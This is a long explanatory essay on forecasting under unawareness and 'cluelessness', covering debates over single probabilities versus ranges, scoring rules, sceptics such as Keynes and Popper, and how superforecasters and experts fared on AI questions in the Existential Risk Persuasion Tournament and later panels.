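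I don't think this follows, because we can compare the models without looking inside them. We can use a record of past outcomes to estimate the total probability of "something else" without describing what it includes, as the naturalist did with moths. People have eaten billions of meals, and they can count how often one killed somebody for a reason no one had suspected. They have no such count for effects on the far future. That is a good reason to think unawareness matters more there, though we can't infer from it whether unawareness matters enough to cross the threshold.

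Another entry is a story about a train whose stops run from clear cases to doubtful ones. At the first, nearly all the passengers would refuse to press a button that is certain to kill everyone. At later stops they must decide whether to prevent attempts at extinction that might fail. Prevention could backfire, because a civilisation that survived such an attempt might become better at avoiding the next. The train eventually reaches a choice that someone might really face, such as trying to persuade the American government to take nuclear risks more seriously, which could backfire in many ways. The main character's companion always gets off before that stop, but she can't say exactly where the border is.

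A vague border can still separate clear cases, just as some men are clearly bald and others clearly not, though no exact number of hairs divides them. But the vagueness weakens DiGiovanni's claim that *every* real choice lies on the far side, because he has to show this for choices near the border too. He has since said that he claims only a difference of degree between everyday choices and impartial ones. Lewis also calls the difference one of degree, so they disagree about its size, and neither has a measure of it.

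Another objection is that the threshold doesn't apply to people who don't try to add up all the consequences. If a donor has a good reason to favour one charity and knows of no comparable reason against it, she can act on that reason, just as a physicist can expect the sun to rise without surveying every unknown process that might stop it. DiGiovanni answers that the balance of the donor's reasons must favour the charity, and that he has given positive arguments that weighty considerations lie undiscovered on both sides. The physicist, unlike the donor, meets both of DiGiovanni's conditions because she has a tested theory and a very long record.

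*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, an essay posted during the forum's week of discussion, compares these worries with radical scepticism, the view that we can't know even that an external world exists. If people could hold only beliefs they could prove to a determined sceptic, they would have almost none. This is a fair objection to demanding proof, but DiGiovanni says he asks only for more justification for one verdict than for its opposite, which an ordinary event forecast can often supply.

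### Ten to fifty years

As a compromise, mal_graham, a participant in the July session, suggested that the risk from things nobody has thought of might be small enough to ignore over the next 10 to 50 years, at least in some circumstances, and might become unavoidable only for people trying to help beings in the far future.

Tetlock's long-range forecasts give this some support. The nuclear specialists were still fairly accurate after 25 years, on questions he had chosen because the answers change slowly. But the length of a forecast is a poor guide to how much can change. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki less than seven years later. A forecaster could have ignored fission when predicting Sweden's borders over those years, but not when predicting how the war with Japan would end.

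DiGiovanni argues that unawareness depends on how many ways things could go and how familiar they are. If advanced AI speeds up technology enough, he thinks, people today could be as unaware of the next five to ten years as people in 1900 were of the century ahead. That acceleration is itself something to forecast. A forecaster who thinks it has a 20% chance of happening by 2035 could use the past record for the 80% of cases without it and spread her probability far more widely for the 20% with it. This might change her answer only a little on a question such as whether a particular treaty will still be in force.

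### Learning from past surprises

DiGiovanni also argues from history that large surprises are still to come. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill imagine people in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the long-run future. They would probably have overlooked the benefits of science, and might have tried to spread Christianity instead, perhaps by violence. DiGiovanni adds modern cases in which a new consideration made an apparently good action seem bad. Early warnings about advanced AI may have encouraged people to found the companies now building it. Campaigns against eating beef may have increased animal suffering, because people who switch to chicken eat many more animals for the same amount of meat. He reasons that if such discoveries keep coming, there are probably more that would reverse our present judgements.

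West doubts that these are cases of unawareness. He thinks people knew about these risks but misjudged their size. He recalls that Bostrom had named the danger of drawing attention to harmful ideas by 2011, and that in 2015 someone told him an early AI safety organisation was doing net harm for this reason. He thinks he read about the switch from beef to chicken in an article from 2007. He has also seen fewer fundamental surprises over time, and says that discussions among effective altruists now sound like more precise versions of those in 2016. He allows that they may be bad at looking for surprises, or that the next big one hasn't arrived yet.

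DiGiovanni replies that many of West's examples are cases of coarse awareness, in which people had thought of the risk in general terms but gave it too little weight because they hadn't worked out how it would happen. This explanation is plausible for the warnings about AI, but it also makes the induction harder to test, since almost any underestimated risk will look like coarse awareness once somebody has described it in detail. A better test would be whether the detailed description, with no new facts, would have changed people's estimates at the time.

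According to mal_graham, effective altruism is too young a movement to be the right place to look, and gunpowder is a better example. The Chinese alchemists who discovered it were looking for a way to live forever, and nothing in that aim would have led them to think of guns. West replies that such old examples may be less compelling than they seem, because research on historical persistence generally finds weaker lasting effects than one might expect.

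All of these lists have a selection problem, because people collect reversals but don't list the actions that turned out roughly as expected. Ten reversals would suggest about a 50% chance that the next action will be reversed if they came from 20 actions, but only a 1% chance if they came from 1,000. The lists also omit reversals that nobody has discovered yet, which biases them in the other direction. A researcher could do better by choosing a foundation and a year without looking at the results, then counting how many of all the projects it funded that year later appeared harmful for a reason nobody had mentioned at the start. This would still measure only apparent reversals, since the total consequences would remain unknown.

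Event forecasters already have a count of this kind, because their calibration records include their successes as well as any failures caused by mechanisms they had never considered. DiGiovanni suggests using such records to test how far forecasting skill carries over. Researchers could compare fields where people have often discovered important new considerations with fields where they rarely have, and see which forecasting methods stay accurate as discoveries become more frequent. If some methods stayed accurate even in the fields with the most surprises, Lewis would have much better grounds for extending the record to questions about AI. If accuracy fell steeply, forecasters would at least learn how much less confident to be.

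## Should a forecaster give one number, a range or none?

Suppose a government asks a forecaster in 2026 which source will generate the most electricity in 2100. She lists solar, wind, water, fossil fuels, nuclear fission and nuclear fusion, and must then decide what to do about "something else". A forecaster looking 74 years ahead in 1926 could not have listed nuclear fission, which had not been discovered, but her list would still have included coal, the leading source in 2000.

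Past lists don't settle how likely a forecaster's list of energy sources is to miss the leading one in 2100. Suppose, with invented figures, that old lists of energy sources missed the eventual leader in 5% of cases, while old lists for all kinds of technology missed it in 40%. The forecaster could choose a number in between, such as 20%, report the whole range from 5% to 40%, or give no figure on the grounds that nobody knows what people will invent by 2100.

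### One number

The usual argument for a single number is that people have to act. Suppose a forecaster is offered a ticket that pays £100 if the leading source in 2100 is not on the list. Ignoring the long wait, if she would pay £15 for the ticket but not £25, she is acting as if the probability were between 15% and 25%, whatever she says. DiGiovanni quotes the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, who argues that every decision is a kind of bet and that even waiting is a choice. DiGiovanni replies that having to choose doesn't give anyone a reason to favour one option. Someone who must pick one of two sealed boxes still has no evidence about what is inside.

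The philosopher Adam Elga made a sharper argument in 2010, using a pair of bets. Here is a version for the electricity question:

| | Leading source is on the list | Leading source is something else |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | wins £25 | loses £80 |
| Bet B | loses £20 | wins £85 |
| Both bets | wins £5 | wins £5 |

Anyone with a single probability for "something else" will want at least one of these bets, because A is favourable below about 24% and B is favourable above about 19%. With a range of 5% to 40%, each bet is favourable at one end and unfavourable at the other, so a forecaster may turn down both and miss out on a certain £5. If she considers the bets together, she can accept both and gain £5 at every probability in her range. But Elga offers the bets one after the other, so the forecaster has to remember the first when she judges the second.

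Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill think that unawareness is no deeper a problem for giving a single number than ordinary uncertainty is. As DiGiovanni summarises their view, in both cases people lack information about the consequences but can still weigh the possibilities against each other. He replies that people who are unaware of some outcomes, unlike those who are merely uncertain, can't say exactly which outcomes they are weighing. This difference matters less for the ticket, which pays the same for every unlisted source, than for choices that depend on how good or bad the unlisted outcomes would be.

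A best guess may be useful even if it is only slightly better than chance. If someone picks the better of two actions 51% of the time, and each choice gains or loses one unit, she gains 0.02 units per choice on average. Lewis thinks forecasting records make an edge of at least this size probable, even for distant consequences. DiGiovanni counters those records with the risk of bias, and says an intuition about how to weigh the two doesn't help because it is only one more piece of evidence to weigh.

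Lewis and Carl Shulman also defend single numbers on the grounds that coarser probabilities lead to worse predictions and decisions. The rounding experiment supports them on geopolitics. DiGiovanni objects that this argument begs the question. To say which method makes better decisions on average, people must choose a set of past problems and assume that the present problem resembles a random draw from it, which already amounts to a precise belief. That assumption is reasonable for a question about next year's elections, but for electricity in 2100 the forecaster has at least two sets of past cases to choose from, and they give 5% and 40%.

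### A range

DiGiovanni prefers ranges because he thinks any single number would be arbitrary when the evidence doesn't favour it over nearby numbers. A forecaster in that position can easily say 20%, but she has no reason to prefer it to 12% or 31%.

DiGiovanni calls the electricity forecaster's "5% to 40%" irreducibly indeterminate, meaning that her evidence and principles don't pick out any one number, so there is none for her to discover by thinking longer. If she instead believed that one number in the range was right but didn't know which, she could average over the possibilities. For example, someone who believes that an urn contains either 5% or 40% red balls, and thinks both equally likely, should give a 22.5% chance to drawing red. The forecaster has no such weights for the numbers in her range.

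The difference affects her choices. Her range makes the £100 ticket worth between £5 and £40. If someone offers her £20 in cash instead, the cash is better at some probabilities in her range and worse at others, so she can't rank the two. She isn't indifferent either. If she were, one more pound would make her prefer the cash, but £21 is still worth less than the ticket if the probability is 40% and more if it is 5%. She clearly prefers the cash only when it exceeds £40.

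Two options can sometimes be compared even when their ranges overlap. A second ticket that pays £101 on the same event is worth between £5.05 and £40.40. That range overlaps almost completely with the first ticket's, but the second ticket is worth more at every probability above zero. DiGiovanni applies the same test to actions in general, counting one as better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every set of probabilities that the evidence allows.

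He applies it to AI control, which is research on preventing AI systems from doing harm even if nobody can trust them. He considers four outcomes: the values of AIs become permanent, those of benevolent humans do, those of malevolent humans do, or something else happens. He guesses that working on AI control would change the chance of AI values becoming permanent by between −2 and +1 percentage points, and the chance of benevolent human values becoming permanent by between −0.5 and +1. If we count the benevolent outcome as 1 and the others as 0, which is cruder than his own model, the work is worth between −0.005 and +0.01, so the test is inconclusive.

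Greaves and MacAskill accept that some imprecision may be reasonable, but doubt that it is wide enough to undermine the case for work such as reducing AI risk. In a passage that DiGiovanni quotes, they say that no reasonable set of probabilities includes one on which this work saves as few as 0.001 lives per $100. DiGiovanni thinks they underestimate how often it could backfire. Using a range therefore leads to his conclusion that altruists should suspend judgment only if the range is wide enough to include harm.

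A critic can ask why a forecaster's range ends at 40% and not 43%. DiGiovanni admits that he pulled his AI figures out of thin air, but he regards ranges as the least bad way to represent a vague state of mind. He asks why anyone would respond to arbitrary ends by picking a single number between them, which would be even more arbitrary. That is a fair answer when any sensible ends would lead to the same decision. But if moving one end by three points would change the decision, then the decision depends on an arbitrary number, just as it would with a single estimate.

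Ranges can also lead a forecaster into a losing series of trades. Suppose she holds £21. She can't rank it against the ticket, so she may swap it for the ticket. She can't rank the ticket against £20 either, so she may then swap the ticket for £20, making a certain loss of £1. DiGiovanni answers that the argument depends on decision-tree separability, the principle that a person must judge each choice by the options ahead of her and ignore those she has given up. If she rejects the principle, she can take the original £21 into account and refuse the second swap. But then two people with the same beliefs and the same ticket may have to choose differently because of what they used to own.

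### Scoring a range

A tournament that accepted ranges would have to score them, and the obvious methods don't work. The table shows three ways to apply the Brier score, on the 0-to-1 scale, to the range of 5% to 40%.

| Which number to score | If it happens | If it doesn't | Why the rule fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The end closer to the truth | 0.36 | 0.0025 | "0% to 100%" always gets a perfect score |
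| The end further from the truth | 0.90 | 0.16 | "20%" scores better either way (0.64 and 0.04) |
| The midpoint | 0.60 | 0.05 | "22.5%" gets the same score |

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2012), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, proved that no score consisting of one number can reward honest ranges in the way that the Brier score rewards honest probabilities. Roughly, the reason is that a good scoring rule must also discourage a forecaster who believes in one number from reporting a range. But under any smooth rule that does this, some single number will score at least as well as any given range, whether or not the event happens. So a forecaster who honestly holds a range has nothing to gain by reporting it.

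They did find a way round the result, which is to compare forecasts on several scores in a fixed order. This rewards honest ranges from forecasters who judge their options by the worst case. Organisers could also check many ranges together. If a forecaster gives 5% to 40% for each of 200 unrelated events, roughly 10 to 80 of them should happen. A range of 0% to 100% would always pass, so organisers would have to penalise wide ranges and decide how heavily.

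A tournament will push the forecaster to report a single number, but that doesn't show that her belief is really a single number. If she wants other people to be able to compare her record, 20% is a more useful answer than a range of 5% to 40%. A government choosing a policy would do well to ask for the range too, because it needs to know whether its decision would still make sense at either end.

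### Do the unknowns cancel out?

Some defenders of single numbers say that the unknown can be left out of a comparison. If nobody knows whether the consequences a forecaster has missed are good or bad, the good and the bad should balance on average. MacAskill takes this view of the distant effects of everyday actions, such as changes in who gets born. Soares says much the same of forecasts. If he has no idea what the surprises will be, and no reason to think they make an event more or less likely, he leaves his probability unchanged and expects it to change more in future.

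DiGiovanni answers that each discovery breaks the symmetry. Suppose a government is considering a continental grid to carry solar power, and assumes that unknown energy sources are as likely to make the grid more valuable as less. Then someone conceives of a cheap basement generator for every house, which would make the grid nearly useless. The planners can now count this possibility, but they must also reconsider what remains in the catch-all. They may have been overlooking small local devices in general, with more still to come, or they may have just found the main threat to the grid, so that what remains is more favourable to it than before. These reasons would balance exactly only by coincidence.

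Someone who believes in cancelling out can reply that a balanced judgment today isn't a mistake just because later evidence might tip it. One half was the right probability for Joyce's coin from the symmetrical urn before any tosses, even if ten tosses would later change it. DiGiovanni's better point is that we are no longer in that starting position, because people have already made many discoveries about energy, or about doing good, that give them reasons on both sides. When a reader suggested simply using this information to improve the estimate, DiGiovanni replied that it points in several directions, and that not knowing how to update is different from having nothing to update on.

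One entry to the forum's 2026 competition defends cancelling out with an example in which Alice has made two hidden piles of objects and you have to guess which is heavier. She is right-handed, which may favour the right pile, but she reads from left to right, which may favour the left. The entrant thinks it reasonable to expect no difference in weight on average. A reader proposed a test in which a light wind blows a little dust from one pile to the other. Anyone who would now bet on the pile that gained dust must have thought that the earlier reasons balanced almost exactly. Many people would feel that the dust is almost no evidence, but a bettor who has to choose a pile has no better reason to go on.

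### Agents who act on best guesses

The competition, officially the Cluelessness Critiques Competition, offered up to $50,000 for a decisive critique or an original solution, according to PhilEvents' *CFP*. The judges, who included DiGiovanni, didn't award the prize. One entry, *The Learning Trap* (dan.pandori, 2026), uses simulated agents to test the competing claims about single numbers. Claude Fable 5, an AI model made by Anthropic, wrote the essay and the code. The entrant chose the line of argument, read the code and reproduced the results.

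In the first simulation, each agent has 500 turns. On each turn it can take a safe option worth nothing, or try one of ten projects, about half of which do harm. Trying a project gives a noisy reading of its value. One agent starts with a single set of probabilities. Two others start with a range, in which a project's average value could be anywhere from −1.5 to +1.5. The cautious one tries a project only if it looks good across the whole range, and the free-picking one chooses at random among the options it can't rule out.

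Over 300 runs, the agent with precise probabilities earned about 661 on average and the free-picking agent about 670, a difference well within what chance could produce. The cautious agent never tried anything, so it earned zero and its range never narrowed. The free-picking agent began with eleven options it couldn't rule out and ended with one. So using ranges lowered earnings little, if at all, in this simulation, provided the agent still acted when it couldn't compare its options.

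A second simulation removes the feedback, and the agent chooses only once between two actions with equal and opposite values. Acting on a best guess then does no better than tossing a coin. dan.pandori advises critics to concede the point, but the result follows from the program's assumption that guesses are independent of the truth. Lewis claims that real guesses are slightly correlated with the truth, which this simulation can't test.

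The third model gives an agent T turns and a choice between a familiar activity worth 1 per turn and an unfamiliar one. With probability p the unfamiliar activity is worth 2 per turn. Otherwise it causes a single loss of 50, and the agent goes home. Exploring therefore gains T if it goes well and costs 51 if it goes badly, including the missed turn, so it is worthwhile when

p > 51 / (T + 51)

Exploring is better when p is above 84% for 10 turns, 34% for 100 and 9% for 500. An agent whose range for p runs from 15% to 90% can't decide with 100 turns, but with 500, exploring is better at every probability in the range. dan.pandori concludes that people who can't compare single actions may still be able to compare policies, because acting makes them aware of things they had missed.

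DiGiovanni made three objections in the comments. First, he had denied that impartial reasons favour anything other than inaction, but had never recommended inaction as a default. Second, one visit is enough in the model, but becoming aware of all the considerations that decide whether an action does good is much harder than becoming aware of some new ones. Third, nobody knows T. If T could be anything from 100 to 500, exploring loses about 28 on average at the worst combination, so the comparison is no longer settled. His objections are strong for effects on the far future, but a forecaster who answers questions every month is much closer to the first simulation, because she finds out how she did.

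### Discounting fragile arguments

Another entrant accepts DiGiovanni's account of imprecision but proposes ignoring most of the arguments that cause it, namely those that combine a small chance of an enormous effect with great sensitivity to uncertain assumptions. The entrant proposes a prior for the difference in value between two randomly chosen actions. This prior is symmetrical around zero and has a small spread, about the range of value that one person's life might cover.

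If the prior is a bell curve with standard deviation τ, and an argument gives an estimate x with standard error σ, the revised estimate is

x × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

If τ is 1, a well-measured benefit of 3, with an error of 0.5, shrinks only to 2.4. A speculative benefit of a million, with an error of ten million, shrinks to 0.00000001. A donor could then count the measured effects of malaria nets and ignore guesses about their effects on the next thousand years.

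This argument depends on the spread being small. If one choice in a billion changes the future by 10¹⁵ units, for better or worse, the variance τ² is 10²¹, and the same formula barely changes the speculative estimate of a million. The entrant doesn't claim to know that the spread is small, but defends the assumption on pragmatic grounds, using the example of a gambler who has seen 99 of the 100 balls in a box, all of them red. If she began by treating every possible colouring as equally likely, the last ball still has a 50% chance of being red, and nothing she saw could have taught her about the balls she hadn't seen. If she began by favouring simple patterns, the chance is above 99%. She may as well act on the second prior, because evidence can help her only under that one.

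It is a sensible policy for someone who has to act and sees no fact that makes one prior correct. But unlike the gambler's prior, which lets her use her evidence, the donor's prior excludes some of the evidence from consideration. DiGiovanni could fairly say that the donor has chosen to ignore the distant effects without giving a reason to think they are small.

### No number at all

John Maynard Keynes would have declined to give the government a figure. In a 1937 passage that Commoncog's *Forecasting Under Uncertainty* reproduces, he wrote "We simply do not know" about matters for which he saw no scientific basis for calculating a probability. His examples were the prospect of a European war, the price of copper and the rate of interest in twenty years' time, the obsolescence of a new invention, and the place of private wealth in the society of 1970. He distinguished these from roulette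 and life expectancy.

The economists John Kay and Mervyn King revived this view in *Radical Uncertainty* (2020). They think that numbers for such questions give false confidence, and that decision makers should ask what is going on and look for plans that would work in many futures. Their advice suits the electricity question in one respect, because a government that keeps its grid adaptable doesn't need to know whether "something else" has a 5% or a 40% chance. But adaptability costs money, and to decide how much to spend, the government has to judge how likely it is to need that adaptability.

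Karl Popper had a more precise reason for refusing. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued that the growth of knowledge strongly affects history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will come to know, since anyone who could would know it already. He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history. The physicist David Deutsch built on this argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), where he calls attempts to foresee the effects of future knowledge "prophecy". He remarks that people in 1900 didn't consider nuclear power or the internet unlikely, because they hadn't conceived of them.

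Popper's argument implies that a forecaster can't describe the invention that will lead in 2100, but the forecaster can still put a price on the £100 ticket, because it pays out on any unlisted source. A follower of Popper could reply that the rate of invention also depends on inventions nobody has made, so past rates are no guide. This is a good reason to distrust both the 5% and the 40%, but some figures are still worse than others, since few people would pay £99 for the ticket.

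Philip Tetlock and Joseph Cerniglia answer the sceptics with evidence from forecasting tournaments. In a paper that Commoncog quotes, they recall how IARPA's scientific advisers reasoned that, even if every war and election is unique, researchers can test forecasts on a set of such "allegedly unique events". If the numbers were meaningless, three things would be impossible: forecasting these events consistently better than other people, improving through training and teamwork, and using a formula to beat a simple average of the forecasts. The tournaments showed that all three were possible.

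This answers Keynes's first example, at least over short periods, because forecasters can give useful odds on a war within a year. We can conclude much less from it about copper prices in twenty years. According to Commoncog, forecasts more than about five years ahead are no better than chance, though the nuclear specialists in Tetlock's 25-year study did better than that. Private wealth in 1970 is harder still, because a forecaster in 1937 would first have had to say which features of that society she meant.

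Refusing also has a drawback that Keynes doesn't mention. If the electricity forecaster gives probabilities for her six named sources but none for the rest, her readers will probably scale the six up to 100% and then plan as though she had given "something else" no chance.

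## How have superforecasters done on AI so far?

Between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which Tetlock helped to found. They answered 172 questions about dangers such as AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Keynes would probably have refused to answer most of these questions. FRI could score some of the answers within two or three years, but other questions were about events as late as 2100.

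Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, explains that the tournament had four stages, in which participants worked in teams to refine their forecasts and the reasons for them. FRI gave prizes for good explanations. Because nobody could settle some questions for decades, FRI also asked participants to predict what the other superforecasters and experts would say about dates after 2030, and rewarded those who came closest. This method, called reciprocal scoring, gives people a reason to think hard, but it can't detect a possibility that everyone has missed. If all 169 participants had overlooked the same danger, they could still have predicted one another's answers well. Hadshar notes that superforecasters did better than experts on this measure because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, perhaps as a result of being a small group who often discuss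 forecasts with each other.

The two sides disagreed most about AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views. The short-term questions offered a better check on those views than either side's arguments, and by mid-2025 FRI could score 38 of these questions.

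### The questions with known answers

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the most striking results are about AI. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to what AI systems later achieved.

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (problems from mathematics contests) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
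| MMLU (multiple-choice exams, from high school to postgraduate level) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long passages of text) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters expected less than the experts every time. Both groups were most surprised by AI's performance at the Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians.

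This comparison rests on only four questions, and they overlap. If the four results were independent, the superforecasters would have given the whole set a probability of about 1 in 32,000 and the experts about 1 in 500, so the evidence would favour the experts by about 65 to one. But a large part of all four results is due to language models improving faster than people expected. If we count the results as a single surprise, the evidence favours the experts by a factor of only two to four. The tournament also had few AI experts. According to Hadshar, only nine answered the question about when advanced AI would arrive.

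Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the gap between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and chance could easily produce a difference that small. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse than either, at about the 3rd percentile.

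The superforecasters were less accurate than the experts on AI but more accurate on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The superforecasters had expected less progress than the experts in both fields, so their low AI forecasts may have come more from a general expectation of slow change than from anything they failed to imagine about AI.

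That expectation often scored well in the tournament. Individual forecasters did not beat a simple algorithm that predicted no change, or another that extended the current trend. FRI explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median did not clearly beat the trend algorithm.

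### Forecasts since 2025

FRI now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public repeatedly over three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the panel's forecasts fall far short of what the heads of AI companies have warned about. FRI has since said, in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, which includes forecasts of coding benchmarks, that recent results suggest the panel's median expert is substantially underestimating progress. In 2022, the experts had been less cautious about AI than the superforecasters.

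Other forecasts have done better over a single year. Epoch AI, in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, compared a survey's median forecasts with results on five benchmarks. The forecasts were about right for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and RE-Bench, which tests AI research skills. They were fairly close for OSWorld, which tests computer use, and SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity exercises, the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Epoch AI suspects that some respondents reasoned from the difficulty of the exercises instead of extending the existing trend. Others may have overestimated how reluctant AI companies would be to publish high scores on a hacking test.

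Forecasters may predict a benchmark score correctly and still learn little about what AI can do, because the benchmark may be a poor measure of ability. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that SWE-bench Verified was no longer a useful measure of coding ability, partly because leading models had seen some of the problems during training.

The length of task that AI can complete is another named quantity. METR, which tests AI models, measures a task's length by how long skilled people take to do it, then estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put this "time horizon" at 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours.

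FRI asked its panel to forecast METR's time horizon in the survey behind *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026. A forecaster answering such a question knows exactly what METR measures and only has to judge how fast it will grow, which is still difficult. Between 2019 and 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months. At that pace, a 12-hour horizon would grow to about 39 hours in a year. It would reach 96 hours if it doubled every four months, as the UK AI Security Institute estimated in May 2026 for a stricter version of the measure.

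It may also be hard to find out which forecasts were right. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and by May 2026 it could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours. Unless METR adds longer tasks, it may not be able to tell whether a forecast of 39 hours or one of 96 was closer.

FRI first reported that the average expert in LEAP saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But a reader pointed out in a forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …* (2025), that the survey had asked what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid" at the end of 2030 as the best description of events. An expert certain that progress would be moderate could still answer 23% if she expected 23% of the panel to choose "rapid". FRI has since revised its report, according to a comment on its *Introducing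 LEAP*.

### Which misses came from unawareness?

A score on MATH or MMLU has to lie between 0% and 100%, so no forecaster could have failed to conceive of the actual result. Their forecasts were too low. They also knew the main route to high scores. In 2022, Hadshar collected the teams' arguments, and one argument for faster progress was that "scaling laws may hold", which means that models would keep improving predictably as companies trained them with more data and computing power. Other teams answered that the laws might fail or that training data might run out. All these forecasters were able to consider the possibility that scaling would continue, but most gave it too little weight.

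The tournament's forecasters could also have learned from earlier mistakes. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) discusses forecasts of both benchmarks that its author had commissioned before the tournament. When he checked them in 2022, the actual scores were in the far upper tail of what the forecasters had expected, and he admits that he and other experts had made the same error. Some tournament teams did mention that AI had recently beaten predictions. Others recalled that the inventor Ray Kurzweil and others had predicted advanced AI too early. Either record could serve as a base rate, the first as a reason to raise an estimate and the second as a reason to lower it, but the record of benchmark forecasts was the closer match for a question about a benchmark score two years ahead.

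The Olympiad result is a better candidate for an outcome reached by an unlisted route. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that their language models had reached gold-medal level by writing proofs in ordinary language. AI companies had been improving such models by having them reason at length about problems and rewarding the reasoning that led to correct answers. Hadshar's list of reasons to expect fast progress doesn't include this method, but the list summarises arguments about AI in general, so an individual forecaster may well have considered the method. By 2022, researchers knew that language models did better at mathematics when they wrote out their steps. People who followed the research probably had coarse awareness of the method, but it may have been new to many who didn't.

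The Olympiad question counted a gold medal won by an AI system using any method, and some teams allowed for surprises in general terms. They suggested that quantum computing or some other novel technology might speed AI up, and that "unforeseen blockers" might slow it down. The superforecasters' 2.3% doesn't show whether they gave too little weight to surprises that might speed AI up or misjudged the methods they knew. One hypothetical forecaster could reach 2.3% by giving 2% to success by known methods and 0.3% to success by unknown ones, while another could give 0.3% and 2%. Both would get the same score, although only the second allowed much for what she hadn't thought of.

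Examples of developments that nobody asked about are harder to establish. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, a month after the tournament's forecasts closed. The AI questions that FRI and Hadshar discuss are about benchmarks, the Olympiad, the arrival of advanced AI, its dangers, and economic measures such as research spending. None is about how many people would soon be using a chatbot. But the organisers had clearly thought about machines that converse, because a system had to pass a two-hour Turing test to count as "advanced AI" in the tournament. In a Turing test, judges try to tell from a conversation whether they are talking to a machine. The organisers could have asked how many people would use such a system, so the missing question isn't evidence that its popularity was inconceivable.

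METR's time horizon is a clearer case, because METR introduced the measure only in 2025. In 2022 someone could have asked what jobs AI would be able to do in three years, but not what METR's figure would be. None of the AI questions that FRI and Hadshar discuss asks when AI would match superforecasters at forecasting, either. By February 2026 FRI, which runs a test of AI forecasting called ForecastBench, was asking its panel that question. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects that FRI's summary of the answers left out important nuance, though Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the matter. In July, FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several models were already statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

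The panel's ninth and latest wave, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, includes questions about when a major government will restrict the release of an AI model and how much money people will lose to cybercrime. In 2022, some teams had mentioned deliberate slowdowns of AI development as a reason to expect advanced AI later. The question about government restrictions is a more precise version of that idea, which FRI can score. Awareness often grows this way in a forecasting tournament, with someone describing a possibility vaguely, events making it look more important, and an organiser then writing a question about it.

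### Should people defer to superforecasters on AI?

Thomas Larsen, an AI safety researcher, thinks superforecasters' opinions about AI should hardly change anyone else's. He would defer to people with a good record on the subject in question, but he considers the superforecasters' record on AI bad because they have repeatedly underestimated progress on benchmarks. He would also defer to people who had passed a demanding selection for knowledge of a subject, as mathematicians have, or who kept changing his mind with correct arguments, but he doesn't think superforecasters meet either condition. The ones he has met seemed sensible but knew little about AI and relied on base rates, such as how rarely a new technology has threatened humanity. He thinks those are the wrong cases to count, because a machine more intelligent than people resembles a new species more than a new technology.

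Other critics say that some superforecasters are unaware of arguments that specialists have discussed for years. A former Metaculus employee recalls asking professional forecasters about AI and often finding that they knew almost none of the reasons for thinking it might transform the world, and had little interest in hearing them. This is unawareness in the ordinary sense, which forecasters could correct by reading, since other people had already conceived of the possibilities.

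Reading and discussion may not bring her closer to the specialists' view, though. In a later FRI project, 22 people with strongly opposed views on AI risk each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, FRI's research director says that by the end they understood one another's arguments but had hardly converged. He accepts that readers may judge the quality of the discussion differently. If he is right that they understood the arguments, ignorance of them can't explain most of their remaining disagreement. It might still explain why other superforecasters gave low figures for AI benchmarks.

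The case for superforecasters is that many questions about AI are not mainly technical. Forecasting whether AI will replace most office work in a country by 2035 requires judging what AI will be able to do, how quickly companies will adopt it, and whether governments, courts or unions will obstruct it. A person who builds AI models may know much more than a superforecaster about the first but much less about the others, and nobody has a proven record on all of them together. Defenders of this view also warn that when a question has no clear expert, people often conclude that they should trust their own judgment more, even though it has no better record.

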